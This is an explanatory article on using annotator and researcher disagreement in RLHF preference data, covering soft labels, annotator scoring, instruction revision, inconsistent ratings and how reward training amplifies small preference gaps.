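| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Plain factual errors may often decide the comparisons that everyone agrees on, while closer ones depend more on how well a summary selects and organizes its material. A developer who trains only on agreed comparisons might therefore get a reward model that catches errors but judges relevance less well. The evidence for the matched set in particular is weaker, because a random sample should also contain a natural range of agreement, yet it gave a less accurate reward model. Some of the difference may therefore be chance.

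The results fit Stiennon and colleagues' finding that filtering the same data generally hurt accuracy, but they aren't a direct test of soft labels. Soft labels would have let the researchers keep the closest comparisons without treating nearly even preferences as clear ones.

### Scoring annotators against the researchers' split

A developer can also use the researchers' votes to decide how much an annotator's mistake should count. One way is to set the penalty to the share of researchers who chose the more popular response minus the share who agree with the annotator. An annotator who chooses the less popular response then loses 1 point if the researchers split 5–0, 0.6 points if they split 4–1, and 0.2 points if they split 3–2. If the researchers split evenly, the annotator loses no points for either choice.

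Suppose 46% of comparisons are clear to every careful judge, the rest are toss-ups, and the developer knows exactly how opinion divides on each. A careful annotator then never loses a point, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the highest achievable score. The same person would match one researcher's labels only 73% of the time. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons makes a clear mistake on 4.6% of all comparisons, so the developer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one within 64 comparisons. Distinguishing these two annotators with one researcher's labels takes more than 1,000 comparisons.

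With only a few researchers, annotators still lose points on toss-ups, because an odd number of people can't split evenly and a small group often leans one way by chance. On a true toss-up, an annotator loses an average of 0.5 points against one researcher, 0.25 against three and 0.19 against five. The developer could ignore all 3–2 splits, but this would excuse some real mistakes, since five researchers split 3–2 on 18% of comparisons where 84% of judges prefer A.

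Annotators lose no points for their individual choices on toss-ups, but if they nearly always choose the longer response, they teach the reward model to favor length. The developer can detect this pattern by comparing how annotators' and researchers' choices split over many response pairs.

An annotator can still lose points for a view that many users hold but no researcher does. *The Consensus Trap* cites research showing that majority votes typically favor a Western, white and male perspective. Recording splits helps only if people with other views get to vote, and selecting annotators for consistency with experts removes much of the disagreement beforehand. Romberg and colleagues found 18 datasets whose creators selected annotators this way, and only five that balanced the group by some characteristic.

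How much disagreement among researchers matters depends on what the gold label is for. Researchers may be the right people to ask what the developer wants, but a 3–2 split among five colleagues is poor evidence that users divide 60 to 40. To predict users' preferences, the developer should collect labels from users.

### Using splits to improve the instructions

Disagreement can also show that the instructions don't cover a case. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by labeling whether texts of Cold War advice to American leaders discussed an adversary's domestic politics. At first, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include, and guidance for mixed cases, and their agreement rose to 0.64.

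Part of the rise may have come from judging the same texts again after thinking about the rules. But agreement between the researchers and most of the recent language models rose too, which suggests that the written rules themselves helped. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting a keyword is easy to repeat but usually misses much of what researchers want to measure. Similarly, a rule to always prefer the shorter response would bring researchers' agreement close to 100% and make their labels nearly useless. A new rule should settle cases as the developer would after careful thought.

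Models can help experts find the cases that need rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models used an early set of instructions to classify 6,595 statements by tutors. Two education experts then each labeled 60 statements on which the models had disagreed and explained their choices, which took each of them about three hours. A language model used their answers to revise the instructions. The six models then classified 4,032 other statements, and the table shows how often their combined labels matched the experts' agreed labels.

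| Instructions | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without expert input | 53.1% |
| Developed by the two experts over six months | 57.8% |
| Revised by a model using experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors the short method, because the experts had already spent six months learning the task when they explained their choices. It also measures how well models follow the instructions, and people may find a different version easier to use. The results come from one project and two experts, so they may not generalize. Still, disagreement among the models didn't improve the instructions until experts said how to resolve it.

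Experts can't always put their standards into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model imitate nine experts who scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to basic information about their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may have described standards they hadn't used. The study used only one model and one method of editing it, but the result is a reason to test a new rule on fresh comparisons before relying on the rule.

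Changing the question may sometimes work better than adding rules. Ziegler and colleagues suggested in 2019 that annotators could describe the problems with a summary or suggest a correction instead of comparing summaries. Seven annotators split four to three over the two summaries of the post about shopping for a wedding dress. One person might object that the first summary invents a doubt, and another that the second leaves out most of the woman's situation. They would disagree about which summary is better, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real problem.

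Ziegler and colleagues expected this to increase agreement and make quality control easier, but they didn't test it. They also thought some of the practical difficulties would remain even with more labels collected and averaged. A list of problems doesn't directly supply the preference that a reward model needs, so someone still has to decide whether an invented doubt is worse than an omission. The developer can decide this once and apply it consistently, whereas annotators who pick an overall winner decide it again for each comparison, often differently.

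### Preferences that change when people answer again

Recording a split is useful only if the votes reflect what annotators think, and recent research suggests that some don't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people rated similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, 36% of 673 pairs did. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

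Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such a person has no real opinion for the rating to measure. In other cases, people may form an opinion from whatever seems important at that moment. For example, a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. One person rated it 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The inconsistency wasn't purely random, since people whose harm ratings were less consistent also tended to see less harm. The scale may explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the less consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve a reward model. They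 also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly better.

Experts change their answers too. When Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores they collected, but there may have been very few, since the reported percentages are all multiples of one eighth.

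A developer can separate firm disagreement from wavering by asking the same researchers to label the same comparisons again. Suppose five researchers split 3–2 on each of ten comparisons. Researchers with firm but different preferences will repeat nearly every choice, while researchers who each have a 60% chance of picking A will repeat only about 52% of theirs. The second round gives 50 choices to compare with the first, easily enough to tell the two cases apart. Soft labels suit both, but only firm disagreement shows that the researchers want different things.

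This check misses consistent differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding such differences by asking people how they understand the criteria, or by looking for systematic differences between groups.

Repeated labeling can also fail to reveal an influence that affects everyone for a long time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stressful work could change what annotators prefer. They propose a way to test this but don't claim to have measured the effect. Suppose stress raises the chance of choosing a more comforting response from 50% to 60%, and half the labels come from stressed annotators. The recorded share will approach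 55% however many labels the developer collects, and the reward model will learn to score the more comforting response 0.2 points higher. Recording when each person labeled each comparison, and after how many hours of work, would make the hypothesis easier to check.

### Choosing how the model should behave

Even with precise soft labels, a developer still has to decide what the model should do. Training a language model to earn a high reward can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible result of such training when a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its original behavior. If the original model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained model's odds of writing A are

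e^(g / β) to 1

Their news summarization work used a β of 0.1. Ignoring their rescaling of rewards, a gap of 0.41 then gives odds of about 58 to 1, so the model would write A 98% of the time. It would reproduce the researchers' 60–40 split only if β were 1.

The small gap still helps when the responses also differ in other qualities. Suppose A has the more popular style but contains a factual error that lowers its reward by 1 point. With a style gap of 0.41, the correct response B gets the higher reward. If a hard label had raised the gap to 3, A would get the higher reward despite the error.

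When judges disagree, a developer can also set a policy for how the model responds. The policy might be to ask what the user meant when a prompt is unclear, to give a short answer and offer more detail, or to refuse whenever a sizable minority of judges thinks the model should. Researchers can reasonably disagree about the best policy and still apply the chosen one consistently.

Evaluations designed to find a winner in every comparison can penalize such policies. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref comparisons that divided people, compared with 73% of those on which people agreed. They also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. On 21 of these prompts, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the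 response that complied. On six others, a model asked the user for clarification, and that response lost five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks. Otherwise, a model that correctly follows its developer's policy of asking for clarification would score lower.
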